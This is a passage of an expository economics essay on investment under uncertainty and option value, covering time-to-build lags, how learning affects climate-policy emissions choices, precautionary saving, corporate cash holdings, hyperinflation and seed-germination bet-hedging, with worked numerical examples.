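McDonald and Siegel's project starts paying as soon as the company invests. A power station may take many years to build, so a utility that waits until demand is high will face years of shortages. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, study a utility that must meet uncertain demand and loses money both on shortages and on idle capacity. They prove that the utility's next order should depend only on the total capacity it has built or has under construction, because all of it will be ready before anything ordered today.

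The paper then compares construction times of one and eight years. With one year, more uncertainty leads the utility to invest later and build larger plants, as the standard theory predicts for timing. With eight years, uncertainty matters much less, and for plausible figures more of it leads the utility to invest slightly earlier and build smaller plants. If the lag is long enough and the utility doesn't discount the future, its best plan is the same as it would be without uncertainty.

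An earlier model by Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) has a similar result on timing. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) modifies that model so that it has an exact solution. With a short lag, uncertainty reduces investment. With a long enough lag, a little uncertainty increases investment and a lot reduces it, and the range over which uncertainty increases investment grows with the lag.

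Uncertainty can make delay more expensive. For example, a company plans a mine that takes five years to open, costs 100 per ton of copper to run, and can stand idle when the price is too low. The price in the fifth year will be 120 or 80 with equal odds. If the company starts a year late, it misses a profit of 20 per ton if the price is 120 and nothing if it is 80, or 10 on average. If the two possible prices are instead 140 and 60, it misses 20 on average. Volatility makes news more valuable, but here it also increases the average profit lost by waiting for that news.

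This only works if the company has some flexibility after it invests. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, find that longer lags and greater uncertainty stop raising the investment threshold if the project is reversible enough or its growth rate is high enough. Being able to stop a project later can therefore weaken the reason to delay starting it.

Flexible production can also make a project more valuable on average when prices fluctuate. Suppose a factory's profit is the square of its product's price, because a higher price brings in more per unit and makes it worthwhile to produce more. At a price of 10, it earns 100. If the price is 5 or 15 with equal odds, it earns 25 or 225, which averages 125. Economists call such profits convex. Greater volatility therefore raises the factory's value, though it may also raise the threshold that value must reach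 before the firm invests.

Maoz finds that more convex profits widen the range in which uncertainty encourages investment. In a later theoretical paper, Sarkar finds that uncertainty is more likely to encourage investment when demand grows slowly and is not very volatile, and when interest rates and operating costs are high. He adds that most of these predictions remain untested.

### When investing is the only way to learn

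The copper price changes whether or not the company opens its mine, but a drug company can't find out whether a drug works without paying for trials. Freeman raised this objection to quasi-option value, and it applies to much of research and development. In *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, a preliminary paper from 2026, Crouzet and Eberly model a project that brings a fixed prize once the firm has paid all its costs. The firm doesn't know the total cost and can pause at any time.

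If the remaining cost changes by itself, for example because wages rise or fall, more uncertainty makes the firm wait in the hope of a lower cost. If the firm discovers the cost only by spending money, it learns nothing by pausing. In that case, without discounting, it should continue as long as the expected remaining cost is below (1 + ½σ²) times the prize. If the volatility σ is 40%, it would start a project with an expected cost of 107 to win a prize of 100, because it can give up if the project turns out to be too expensive and so won't always pay the full cost.

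Crouzet and Eberly also compare types of investment in US data from 1950 to 2024. Private investment in equipment and structures has a correlation of 0.73 with the business cycle, compared with 0.45 for research and development. This fits their theory, since uncertainty tends to rise in recessions. But these figures don't measure how investment responds to uncertainty. Other economists have explained the steadiness of research spending by its opportunity costs or by the costs of adjusting it.

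### Rivals

A rival who may take the opportunity first has much the same effect as a government that cancels unused rights. Suppose each rival claims the copper deposit at a hazard rate of 5% a year. At a volatility of 20%, one rival lowers the investment threshold from 2 to 1.60 times the cost, and four rivals lower it to 1.33. These figures probably understate the pressure to invest early, because real rivals watch the same copper price and are most likely to claim the deposit when the mine is becoming valuable.

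Rivals can also reduce what the project earns after the company has invested. McDonald and Siegel describe an industry in which new firms gradually enter and compete profits away. They represent this with a negative trend. As with the copper substitute, the company has less reason to wait but also less to gain by investing.

Competition doesn't always speed up investment, however. *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment* examines oil and gas companies that may wait to see what their neighbors' wells reveal, since that information is free to them. It looks only at wells drilled after a company has secured the mineral rights and drilled a first well, when the company has little to gain by drilling before its rivals.

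*Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a research race in which results arrive some time after the spending that produced them. A firm has a reason to invest, because the technology is promising, and a reason to hold back, because it may find out that a competitor has already succeeded. Investment repeatedly declines, stops and restarts. If results arrive at once, investment stays constant until the firms become too pessimistic, and then stops for good.

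### Evidence from oil wells, copper mines and factories

*The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Kellogg, 2014) provides some of the most direct evidence, from oil drilling in Texas. Kellogg measured the uncertainty companies faced using the prices of options on oil futures, which reflect how much traders expect the oil price to move. For contracts 18 months ahead, he first had to estimate how volatility varies with the length of the contract, because the usual formula treats volatility as the same for all lengths.

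He then compared drilling with a model of the companies' investment problem. When expected volatility changed, the companies adjusted their drilling by about as much as was optimal in the model. He also found that a company that ignored such changes would lose a significant amount of money, and that the traders' expectations explained drilling better than measures based on past prices. The companies thus seem to have responded to changes in volatility itself, rather than applying one fixed threshold.

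Canadian copper mines offer a less direct test. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* calculates the copper price at which the theory would have each company expand. It finds that the companies' actual decisions are compatible with the theory, which explains both the timing and the size of their investments fairly well. Simulations in which prices return to a normal level suggest that this result doesn't depend much on assuming that prices follow geometric Brownian motion. But managers could also wait for high prices out of caution or because borrowing is hard, so Kellogg's evidence on how companies respond to changing volatility is more convincing.

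*The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment: Some Stylized Facts* (1996) finds that uncertainty reduces investment in a panel of US manufacturing firms, as theories of irreversible investment predict. It finds no evidence that convex profits cause uncertainty to increase investment, or that investors' dislike of market risk explains the reduction. Pindyck and Solimano's *Economic Instability and Aggregate Investment* compares developing and industrialized countries, and finds that more volatile returns on capital affect investment in the way the theory suggests. The effect is only moderate, and it is largest in developing countries.

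## Cutting greenhouse gas emissions: when learning argues for less caution

The planner in the valley could only choose whether to build the dam, whereas a government that limits greenhouse gases chooses how much to emit. In twenty years, it will probably know more about how much harm warming does. Arrow and Fisher's result suggests that it should emit less until then, because gas in the atmosphere is hard to remove. But cutting emissions, or abatement, requires spending on clean power stations and other equipment, and the government can't recover that money if warming turns out to be mild.

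Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, points out that building a dam irreversibly destroys the valley and uses up money that nobody can get back, and both are reasons to wait. In climate policy, greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early, but money spent on abatement can't be recovered, which is a reason to cut them later.

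Money sunk in coal plants is a further reason to act early. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva, 2018) shows that investors should stop building coal plants earlier if the plants can't be converted to other uses. This holds even when the future is known with certainty, because a plant built today will still be standing when a stricter climate policy makes it unprofitable. In the paper's simulations, the effect appears only if the policy is strict enough.

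### Epstein's condition

In 1980, Larry Epstein found a way to tell whether the prospect of learning should raise or lower today's choice. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, state his condition for a decision-maker who chooses a today, receives some information about an unknown state x, and then chooses b. If her beliefs give each state a probability p(x), the best she can expect is

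j(a, p) = max over b of Σ p(x) U(x, a, b),

where U is her total payoff. Epstein's condition concerns j_a, the change in this value when a rises slightly. If j_a is concave in the beliefs p, better information lowers the best a. If it is convex, better information raises the best a. If it is neither, there is no general answer.

The reason is again Jensen's inequality. Suppose a government puts the chance of severe warming at 50% and expects a report that will move it to either 20% or 80%. These two later beliefs average 50%, so the report spreads out the government's beliefs without changing their average. If j_a is concave, its average over 20% and 80% is at most its value at 50%. An extra unit of a is then worth less to a government that expects the report, so it chooses less.

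### When bad news comes too late

In a constructed example, a government chooses a stock of gas today, and 70% of it persists into a second period. The government can then add to what remains but can't remove any. Each unit it emits later is worth 120. Warming is equally likely to be severe or mild. The harm from one more unit of gas equals the size of the later stock plus 80 if warming is severe, or plus 20 if it is mild. The government therefore wants a later stock of 40 if warming is severe and 100 if it is mild. If it doesn't learn which is the case, it aims for 70.

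A stock of 50 today leaves 35, from which the government can reach either target, so no news could make it regret today's choice. Each unit left over replaces one it would have emitted later, a loss of 120 whether or not it learns how severe warming is. A stock of 70 leaves 49. If the government then learns that warming is severe, the stock is already 9 units above the target, and another unit left over does harm of 80 + 49 = 129 instead of 120.

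Because 70% of each unit persists, today's gas has a later cost of 0.7 × 120 = 84 per unit without learning. With learning, the later cost at a stock of 70 is

½ × 84 + ½ × 0.7 × 129 = 87.15.

If another unit today is worth 154 − a, a government that expects to learn nothing chooses a stock of 70, where the benefit is also 84. One that expects to learn solves

154 − a = 84 + 0.35 × (0.7a − 40),

which gives about 67.5. If another unit today is worth only 134 − a, both governments choose 50, and learning makes no difference. The payoffs here are quadratic, and the government is unsure only of the level of marginal damage, not of how fast it rises. In such a case, learning matters only if bad news might come too late.

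Faster natural decay makes that less likely. If only half the gas persisted, a stock of 70 would leave 35, but the government would respond by emitting more. In the first version of the example, it would choose a stock of 94 without learning, which leaves 47, and about 92.4 with learning. Learning would then lower the chosen stock by about 1.6 units instead of 2.5, and it would have no effect if only 30% of the gas persisted. The effect also disappears if the gas never decays, because the government is then so careful that it chooses a stock of only 34.

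Carbon dioxide falls between these cases. Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, cite an estimate that 13–18% of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the air for several thousand years.

Carbon removal also weakens the effect. If the government could remove gas for 125 per unit, an extra unit left over would never cost it more than 125. Learning would then lower today's stock only to 68.25, instead of 67.5. If removal cost no more than 120, the government could undo its mistake without loss, and learning wouldn't matter.

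### When learning is a reason to emit more

The answer can reverse if the government doesn't know how steeply harm rises with the stock. In a second constructed example, each extra unit emitted in the later period is worth 120 minus the number of units the government has already emitted in that period. Each extra unit of gas does harm equal to x times the stock, where x is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Today's emissions leave a stock of 30 units.

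A government that learns nothing plans for the average, x = 1. It emits 45 more units and ends with a stock of 75. An extra unit left over from today then does harm of 0 or 150, which averages 75. An informed government emits 120 if gas is harmless and only 20 if it is harmful. In the harmful case its stock is 50 and an extra unit does harm of 100, so the average is 50. The informed government should emit more today, because an extra unit does a third less harm on average when later emissions will be cut sharply if gas proves harmful.

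One might expect this to change once there is too much gas to correct the mistake. The next table shows that it need not.

| Possible values of x | Gas left from today | Later harm per extra unit left, without learning | With learning | Learning is a reason to emit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | 30 | 75 | 50 | More |
| 0 or 2 | 80 | 100 | 80 | More |
| 1 or 2 | 80 | 120 | 130 | Less |

In the second row, learning is a reason to emit more, even though an informed government would want to remove gas if x is 2 and couldn't. The third row differs only in what the government believes, but there learning is a reason to emit less. So neither of Epstein's conditions can hold in this example.

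Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found the same problem in the simplest model of global warming and derived their own sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect. Narain and Fisher report that this condition no longer held when Ulph and Ulph extended their model to many periods. Ulph and Ulph also added learning to an existing empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, a government that expects better information should cut emissions less.

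### A test for any payoff function

Epstein's condition is hard to check, because one must first solve the later problem to find j. Salanié and Treich replace it with a test on the payoff U itself. For a single later choice b, learning has a predictable effect only if there are two functions d and M, which may depend on a and b but not on x, such that

U_ab + U_bb × d = M × U_b

in every state x. The subscripts denote derivatives, and d measures how much the later choice changes when a rises. If the equation holds, better information raises a when M + ∂d/∂b is positive and lowers it when that sum is negative.

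The equation means that if two sets of beliefs lead to the same later choice after one value of a, they do so after every value. It holds whenever the payoff is linear in the unknown quantity, because the decision-maker then needs to know only its average. Most payoff functions don't satisfy the equation. For those, Salanié and Treich prove that better information can move today's choice in either direction, depending on the beliefs and the information, even if the beliefs vary only slightly.

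Applied to Ulph and Ulph's model, the test gives the sign of

[2 × (−G″/G′) − G‴/(−G″)] + [2 × D″/D′ − D‴/D″],

where G is the benefit of later emissions and D is the damage from the stock. If both are quadratic, the third derivatives are zero and the expression is positive, so learning raises emissions, as in the first row of the table. With suitable logarithmic functions it is zero, and with suitable square-root functions it is negative. Two modelers who agree about the climate could therefore disagree about learning because they chose different curves. The test also leaves out hard limits, such as a ban on negative emissions, which is why the third row can give a different answer.

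Salanié and Treich's interpretation runs against the usual idea of flexibility. In their view, once the later choice's adjustment is taken into account, learning favors the choice today that makes later mistakes more harmful, because a better-informed decision-maker will make fewer of them. In the second example, knowing x is worth 1,200 to a government that left no gas behind and 1,875 to one that left 30 units. Because information is worth more to the government that emitted more, expecting to learn x is a reason to emit.

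Salanié and Treich also question the original irreversibility effect. In a version of Arrow and Fisher's model, the owner of a forest decides how many trees to cut now and how many later, and can't replant. This absolute limit makes learning a reason to cut fewer trees now. Salanié and Treich replace the limit with costs that rise smoothly as the owner approaches it. If the marginal cost rises at an accelerating rate, learning still favors cutting fewer trees now. If it rises at a slowing rate, learning favors cutting more. Few people know which case describes a real forest or the cost of removing carbon.

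### Risk aversion and the precautionary principle

The governments in these examples care only about average payoffs. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) studied a risk-averse government whose later consumption is its gain from emitting minus the damage from the total stock. Their result depends on two properties of the government's utility function v. Absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Absolute prudence, −v‴/v″, is better known as a measure of how strongly uncertainty about the future motivates people to save.

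*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reports that learning lowers emissions if prudence is more than twice risk aversion and raises them if prudence is less than that. This result applies to small risks and to risks with two possible outcomes. For a common family of utility functions, risk aversion is ρ/c and prudence is (ρ + 1)/c, where c is consumption and ρ is a constant. If ρ is ½, prudence is 1.5/c and twice risk aversion is 1/c, so learning is a reason to emit less. If ρ is 2, prudence is 3/c and twice risk aversion is 4/c, so learning is a reason to emit more. If ρ is 1, both are 2/c and learning makes no difference to emissions.

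Two effects probably explain this. A government that expects to learn will be better off later on average, so it has less reason to sacrifice now. But its later consumption will also vary more, because it will act on what it learns, and this gives a prudent government a reason to set more aside.

This weakens one defense of the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should avoid potentially harmful actions until they have good evidence of safety. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich (2012) interpret the principle as a claim about option value, meaning that a more uncertain future calls for more flexibility. They find the claim consistent with the irreversibility effect but consider its economic basis weak, since other effects, such as the wish to pass on more wealth to an uncertain future, can outweigh the irreversibility effect. There may be other grounds for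 precaution, including risk aversion, that don't depend on learning.

### How often does the irreversibility effect fail?

Narain and colleagues think economists have exaggerated the failures of the irreversibility effect. Their first argument is that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can hold when the condition fails. Salanié and Treich call the condition both necessary and sufficient. Both claims can be right, because the condition is necessary for an answer that covers all beliefs and all kinds of information, but one government with particular beliefs may have a clear answer without it.

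Their second argument reinterprets an example from Epstein, in which a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Learning can lead the firm to buy more machines or fewer, which Epstein took as a failure of the irreversibility effect. Narain and colleagues measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can still produce. By this measure, fewer machines give the firm more flexibility if workers can easily replace machines, and more machines do if workers can't. Learning moves the firm toward more flexibility in both cases.

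A government can't use that description to decide whether to emit more or less, though it is a reasonable way to describe a factory. Narain and colleagues accept only two real exceptions, which they consider special cases: an unusually shaped payoff function, and people who care strongly about keeping their consumption even from year to year. They say the effect still holds when benefits are added up over time.

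This seems too strong for climate policy. In the second constructed example, benefits are added up and the payoffs have an ordinary shape, yet learning moves the government away from the low stock that would leave it the most choices. The related paper *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a more useful criterion, which is that the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. In the second example, information becomes less valuable as flexibility increases.

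### Lasting gas against sunk capital

Climate models that include learning give different results for its effect. Ha-Duong's survey describes a model by Stephen Peck and Thomas Teisberg (1993) in which the best emissions over the next 20 or 40 years were roughly the same however the uncertainty was resolved. Charles Kolstad (1994) found that the irreversibility of capital investment had a stronger effect than the persistence of greenhouse gases, except where the damage was catastrophic. Ha-Duong notes that a small net effect could mean that both irreversibilities are large and nearly cancel out.

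Ha-Duong's own model has only four possible policies. The government either cuts emissions sharply until 2020 or carries on almost as usual, and then chooses a ceiling for carbon dioxide of 450 or 550 parts per million. He compares a government that will learn how bad the damage is before it chooses the ceiling with one that must make both choices at the start. In most cases, the persistence of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere matters more than the irreversibility of investment in cutting emissions, so learning favors early cuts. The option value is about half the opportunity cost of those cuts.

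He also considers whether emitting might itself provide information, as drilling does for an oil company, because more carbon dioxide would make warming easier to detect against natural variation. But even the most extreme cuts then under discussion would have lowered the carbon dioxide concentration in 2020 by only 12 parts per million, compared with an expected rise of about 120 since preindustrial times. A government that cut emissions could learn more about clean technology than it lost in information about warming.

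Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. According to Narain and Fisher, Kolstad (1996) found that investment in abatement is lower when capital is irreversible, but that the persistence of greenhouse gas doesn't raise it. They object that he treated capital as irreversible if it wears out slowly. A durable machine may be easy to convert to another use, and they count capital as irreversible only if conversion is prohibitively expensive. They also object that he and the Ulphs treated emissions as irreversible if nobody could remove the gas, even though it might decay by itself. In Narain and Fisher's own theoretical model, slower decay raises long-run investment in abatement, while the cost of converting capital has no effect on it. No one in that model can act on new information, so it can't settle the question about learning.

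Narain and Fisher then ran simulations with learning and concluded, "loosely speaking", that the persistence of greenhouse gases had a stronger effect than sunk capital. But *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk and Irreversibility* (Fisher and Narain, 2002) found the effect of sunk capital "much stronger", and the published article, *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (Fisher and Narain, 2003), also ranks it first. The 1998 model covers many periods and the 2003 model only two, so the reversal may reflect the choice of model more than anything about the climate. Neither ranking seems reliable enough to guide policy.

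The direction of each effect is more consistent. In both the 1998 simulations and the 2003 article, sunk capital lowers early investment in abatement and the persistence of greenhouse gases raises it. Fisher and Narain (2003) also find that early investment is higher if the risk of damage depends on the stock of gas, because cutting emissions then reduces that risk.

### Tipping points nobody can see

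So far, information has arrived regardless of what the government did. In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) study a government that learns only from the fact that no catastrophe has happened yet. Its emissions add to a stock, and once the stock passes an unknown tipping point, the hazard rate of a catastrophe jumps from zero to Δ. Nobody observes when this happens. The catastrophe ends all further payoffs.

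Suppose the tipping point is either at zero, so that the danger is already present, or at some known higher stock. If the government first gives the bad case a probability q, then after t years without a catastrophe, and with the stock still below the higher point, the probability is

q(t) = q e^(−Δt) / (1 − q + q e^(−Δt)).

With q = 50% and a hazard rate of 5% a year, the probability that the tipping point has already been crossed falls to about 27% after twenty years without a disaster. In this model, that good news makes the government more cautious. Extra gas does no further harm once the tipping point has been crossed, so the government has more reason to limit emissions as it grows more hopeful that it hasn't crossed. Guillouet and Martimort call this pseudo-learning, and it adds to the ordinary caution about irreversible steps.

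This government therefore emits more at first than one that knows the danger is still ahead, because it may already be too late, and cuts back as the years pass safely. If the tipping point could lie anywhere up to some maximum, the government raises emissions again as the stock nears that maximum, because it becomes almost certain that it has crossed the tipping point. This later rise would probably be smaller with several tipping points or with damage that keeps growing with the stock. It disappears if the government notices the crossing at once. The government then holds back again because emitting more raises the chance of discovering that the tipping point has arrived, which is bad news.

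In a 2025 model by Laiho and colleagues, which Guillouet and Martimort discuss, many decision-makers learn from one another's actions. They act too late because each ignores what the others would learn from an earlier move, a problem that a single government does not have.

*Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models a series of governments that each take office with the same fixed belief and ignore the years that have passed safely. If these governments are too pessimistic, they emit too much early on because they think the damage is probably done. A constitution that caps early emissions can help. Guillouet and Martimort prove this for cases in which the higher tipping point is either very near or very far, and present it as a foundation for the precautionary principle. If governments are too confident that they haven't crossed a tipping point, the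 same formula can favor a minimum level of emissions instead.

In an earlier abstract of *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort said that decision-makers who can't observe past emissions act cautiously and lose little welfare as a result. They dropped this claim from the revised abstract.

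## Saving and holding cash against an uncertain income

Prudence, which partly determines whether a risk-averse government should emit less while it learns, is a concept from the economics of household saving. A household that doesn't know next year's income, or what it will need to buy, can't stockpile everything it might need, but it can hold money, which will pay for a new boiler, a doctor or a month without work. Heinzel and Peter, in *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*, trace the idea that an uncertain income raises saving to John Maynard Keynes and John Hicks. Hayne Leland (1968) and Agnar Sandmo (1970) were among the first to analyze it mathematically.

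### Why disliking risk is not enough

Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, uses a model with two periods. A household has total wealth w, which includes its average later income, and chooses how much of it to consume now. Its later income also has a random part y, which averages zero. The household chooses c to maximize

u(c) + E[v(w − c + y)],

where u and v are the utility of consumption now and later. At the best c, one more unit is worth as much now as later:

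u′(c) = E[v′(w − c + y)].

Risk affects saving only if it changes the average of v′, the marginal utility of later consumption. A household dislikes risk if v′ falls as consumption rises. But by Jensen's inequality, risk raises the average of v′, and therefore increases saving, only if v′ is also convex, meaning that it falls steeply at low consumption and more gently at high consumption. If v′ is a straight line, risk changes neither its average nor saving.

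In a constructed example, a household earns 100 now and will earn 50 or 150 later with equal odds. There is no interest or discounting. With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/c. If the household saves nothing, another unit is worth 0.01 now and either 0.02 or 0.0067 later, which averages 0.0133. It therefore saves an amount s such that

1/(100 − s) = ½ × 1/(50 + s) + ½ × 1/(150 + s).

This simplifies to s² + 100s = 1,250, so s is about 11.2. If the later income were certain to be 100, the household would save nothing.

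With quadratic utility, marginal utility is linear in consumption, c, for example 200 − c. It is 150 after a bad year and 50 after a good one, so it averages 100, equal to its current value. The household therefore saves nothing whether or not its future income is uncertain, although it dislikes the risk enough to accept a certain 88.2 instead of the gamble.

Kimball, who named absolute prudence, shows that a small risk affects saving about as much as a certain loss equal to half the risk's variance multiplied by absolute prudence. For logarithmic utility, absolute prudence is 2 divided by consumption. In the example, the variance is 2,500 and later consumption averages 111.2, so the equivalent loss is 22.5. The formula is exact in this case, so a household certain to earn only 77.5 later would also save 11.2.

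That loss of 22.5 is larger than the 11.9 of later consumption the household would give up to remove the risk. According to Kimball, the precautionary motive is stronger than risk aversion whenever absolute risk aversion falls as people get richer.

The household in this model makes no decisions in the second period because it consumes whatever it has. If bread were the only good it consumed, a reliable promise of bread would serve it as well as money. Precautionary saving therefore explains why people want reserves, but not why they want reserves they can use for many purposes.

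### Unknown tastes and liquid investments

One reason for wanting a general-purpose reserve is that people don't know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied someone who first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. She considers every menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and she may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Kreps proved that such choices can be explained as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. The value of a menu A is then

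the sum, over possible tastes t, of max over x in A of U(x, t).

For example, a book will be worth 10 to her if she feels like reading and 4 if she would rather go out, while for a concert ticket the values are reversed. If the two moods are equally likely, each item is worth 7 on average, but the right to choose between them later is worth 10. Enough cash to buy either one gives her that right. But we can't infer from her choice of menus how likely she thinks each mood is, because doubling the probability of a mood has the same effect on the sum as doubling the values she assigns to the items in that mood.

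Someone who knows her tastes may still not know which assets to hold. Keynes called the desire to hold money rather than interest-paying assets liquidity preference. He thought that people had at times valued even land for its liquidity, though land is slow to sell and shops don't accept it as payment. An asset's liquidity in his sense may therefore depend as much on whether it keeps its value when expectations change as on how easy it is to spend.

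In *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, Jones and Ostroy (1984) present a simple model in which an investor's demand for money depends on the information she expects to receive. The more her beliefs may change, the more reason she has to hold an asset she can exchange cheaply. They argue that an investor who is less confident in her present beliefs also has more reason to hold such an asset, because the same news will change her mind more.

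In a hypothetical example, an investor has 100, which she can keep in cash or put into one of two shares, A and B. By the end of the year, one share will gain 20 and the other nothing. Each share is equally likely to be the one that gains. Holding a share for the first month pays 3, buying is free and selling costs 8. After a month she gets some news, and can then buy a share or switch to the other one.

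If the news moves A's chance of winning to 60% or 40%, an investor who kept her money buys the likelier share and gains 12 on average. One who bought A at the start gains 13, since selling it after bad news isn't worth the cost. If the news moves the chance to 90% or 10%, the investor who kept her money gains 18 and the one who bought A gains 17, because half the time she pays to switch. Keeping the money is now better, even though A is just as likely to win overall as before.

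The cost of selling only partly explains why money becomes more attractive in Jones and Ostroy's model. Salanié and Treich show that in a version of this model with transaction costs of any form, expecting news has no effect on what the investor buys first. Money becomes more attractive in the original model because the investor can own only a limited amount of each asset and can't sell what she doesn't have. In the example, an investor who could borrow to buy B wouldn't need to sell A first, so liquidity is most valuable to people who can't easily borrow. A borrowing limit also strengthens the precautionary motive of a household close to it, because the household can't spread the effects of one bad year over several later ones.

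### Why companies hold cash

A company that could always borrow would have less reason to hold cash. *Why Are Corporations Holding So Much Cash?* (2013) gives the example of a firm that wants to be ready to buy another, which needs no cash if it can get a loan when the opportunity comes. The precautionary motive should therefore matter most for small firms, which find it harder to get credit, and for firms that spend heavily on innovation, whose future is more uncertain.

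Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009), in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?*, found that the average ratio of cash to assets among US industrial firms more than doubled between 1980 and 2006. By 2006, the average firm could have repaid all its debts with the cash it held. In their 2006 working paper, they reported an increase of 129% between 1980 and 2004.

"Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?" attributes the rise in cash holdings to riskier cash flows, more research and development, and declines in inventories and unpaid customer bills. The first two fit the precautionary motive well. The decline in inventories suggests that part of the rise came from firms replacing inventory with cash as a reserve, since a stock of spare parts also protects a firm, though only against a shortage of those parts.

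Cash holdings may also have risen because managers prefer to keep cash under their own control instead of paying it out to shareholders, which economists call an agency problem. Bates and colleagues found no consistent evidence that this contributed to the increase. Taxes may also have contributed, because for most of this period US multinationals could postpone tax on foreign profits by leaving the money abroad, but this can't explain a rise among firms that operate only at home. The precautionary explanation seems the strongest of the three for the average firm. It may be weaker for the total amount of cash, since large multinationals hold much of it and can usually borrow.

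### When savings lose their value

So far, savings have kept their value. If the household with logarithmic utility instead loses 20% of its savings before the next period, it saves only about 2.8 rather than 11.2. If the loss is 25% or more, it saves nothing. The precautionary motive hasn't weakened, though. With a certain income of 100, the household would want to borrow 12.5 now and repay only 10 later, so income risk still raises its saving by about 15.

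How much the household saves also depends on when the loss occurs. In every row of the table after the first, savings lose 20% on average.

| What happens to savings | Amount saved |
|---|---|
| They keep their value | 11.2 |
| They lose 20% | 2.8 |
| They lose everything with probability 20%, regardless of income | 2.4 |
| They lose 40% if income is high and nothing if it is low | 6.9 |
| They lose 40% if income is low and nothing if it is high | 0 |
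| Savings and later income both lose 20% | 11.2 |

The risk of losing everything has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.8, much as the danger of losing a mining right raised the company's discount rate. If savings lose value only in bad years, they are worth less when the household needs them, as can happen to a worker who keeps her savings in her employer's shares.

In the last row, a fall in the value of money reduces later income as well as savings, and the household saves as much as it did when money kept its value. The logarithm of (50 + s)/P is ln(50 + s) − ln P, so the price level P has no effect on the best s, even if P is uncertain. Janiak and Rojas King (2024) conclude in *Do prudent consumers save against inflation risk?* that prudence isn't sufficient for uncertain prices to raise saving, and logarithmic utility is one of the cases they treat. In the second row, the household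 has less reason to save because its savings lose value while its income doesn't.

A household may then prefer a less flexible reserve that keeps its value better. If the household can store flour and resell it at a 15% loss, it will save about 5.3 in flour instead of 2.8 in money.

### Hyperinflation

The most extreme losses of this kind occur in hyperinflations. Phillip Cagan's 1956 study covered seven of them. In the mildest, in Hungary from 1922 to 1924, prices rose by an average of 46% a month, so a banknote lost almost a third of its value each month. In Hungary after the Second World War, prices rose by an average of 19,800% a month, and a banknote lost 99.5% of its value. Money is a general-purpose resource only as long as other people accept it at a reasonably stable value.

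People respond to hyperinflation by holding less money. Benati (2023), in *The Monetary Dynamics of Hyperinflation Reconsidered*, examined 20 hyperinflations, from the French Revolution to Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Real money balances, the amount of money in circulation divided by the price level, collapsed in all of them.

Benati disagrees with Cagan about the form of the collapse. In Cagan's formula, each additional percentage point of expected inflation reduces real balances by the same proportion. Benati finds that it is usually the proportional rise in inflation that matters, and that balances fall roughly with its square root. A standard model by William Baumol and James Tobin predicts the same. If each trip to the bank costs a, and a person who makes n trips holds an amount of money proportional to 1/n, she wants to minimize

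a × n + π/n,

where π is the inflation rate. The best n is √(π/a), so her money holdings fall with the square root of inflation.

The two formulas can agree at moderate inflation and differ greatly at high inflation. Suppose people halve their real balances when inflation rises from 10% to 40% a month. If inflation then reaches 160%, they halve them again under the square-root rule, but under Cagan's formula they keep only a sixteenth of what they held at 40%. A government that prints money to pay its bills earns roughly the inflation rate times real balances. As inflation rises from 40% to 160%, its revenue therefore doubles under the square-root rule but falls by three quarters under Cagan's.

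Benati finds that in nearly all 20 cases, printing money faster brought in more revenue. This suggests that people kept using money for payments long after it had become a terrible way to save. They held it for shorter periods before spending it.

The decline can also accelerate, because when people expect higher inflation and hold less money, the government has to print faster to raise the same revenue, which pushes prices up further. In Benati's model, a large enough shock can push inflation past an unstable equilibrium, after which it rises without limit. He thinks this is a plausible account of Germany in 1923. Inflation had been very high but not explosive until France occupied the Ruhr that January and the German government's deficit soared. A household that expected inflation to continue at its 1922 rate would have badly underestimated how fast its savings would lose value.

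## Seeds, generalists and specialists in fluctuating environments

Desert annuals, plants that live for a single growing season, have a reserve of seeds in the soil. Some seeds sprout after the first good rain, while others stay dormant even when conditions are right for growth. If no more rain follows, the seedlings die, and only the dormant seeds can produce plants in a later year.

*Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* defines bet-hedging as a strategy that makes reproductive success less variable but lowers its average. Cohen's *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966) calculates how many of a plant's seeds should sprout for its descendants to multiply as fast as possible in the long run.

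### How many seeds should sprout?

*Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* uses a simple version of Cohen's model, with only good and bad years. A seed that sprouts leaves Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A buried seed survives until the next year with probability V. If a share g of the seeds sprouts each year, the number of seeds is multiplied by

gY + (1 − g)V in a good year, and (1 − g)V in a bad one.

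Growth over many years is the product of these yearly factors, so a plain average is misleading. A population that grows tenfold one year and shrinks to a tenth the next has an average factor of 5.05, yet it ends where it began. The logarithm of the population, by contrast, changes by a sum. If good years have probability p and each year is independent of the last, its average yearly change approaches

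p ln[gY + (1 − g)V] + (1 − p) ln[(1 − g)V].

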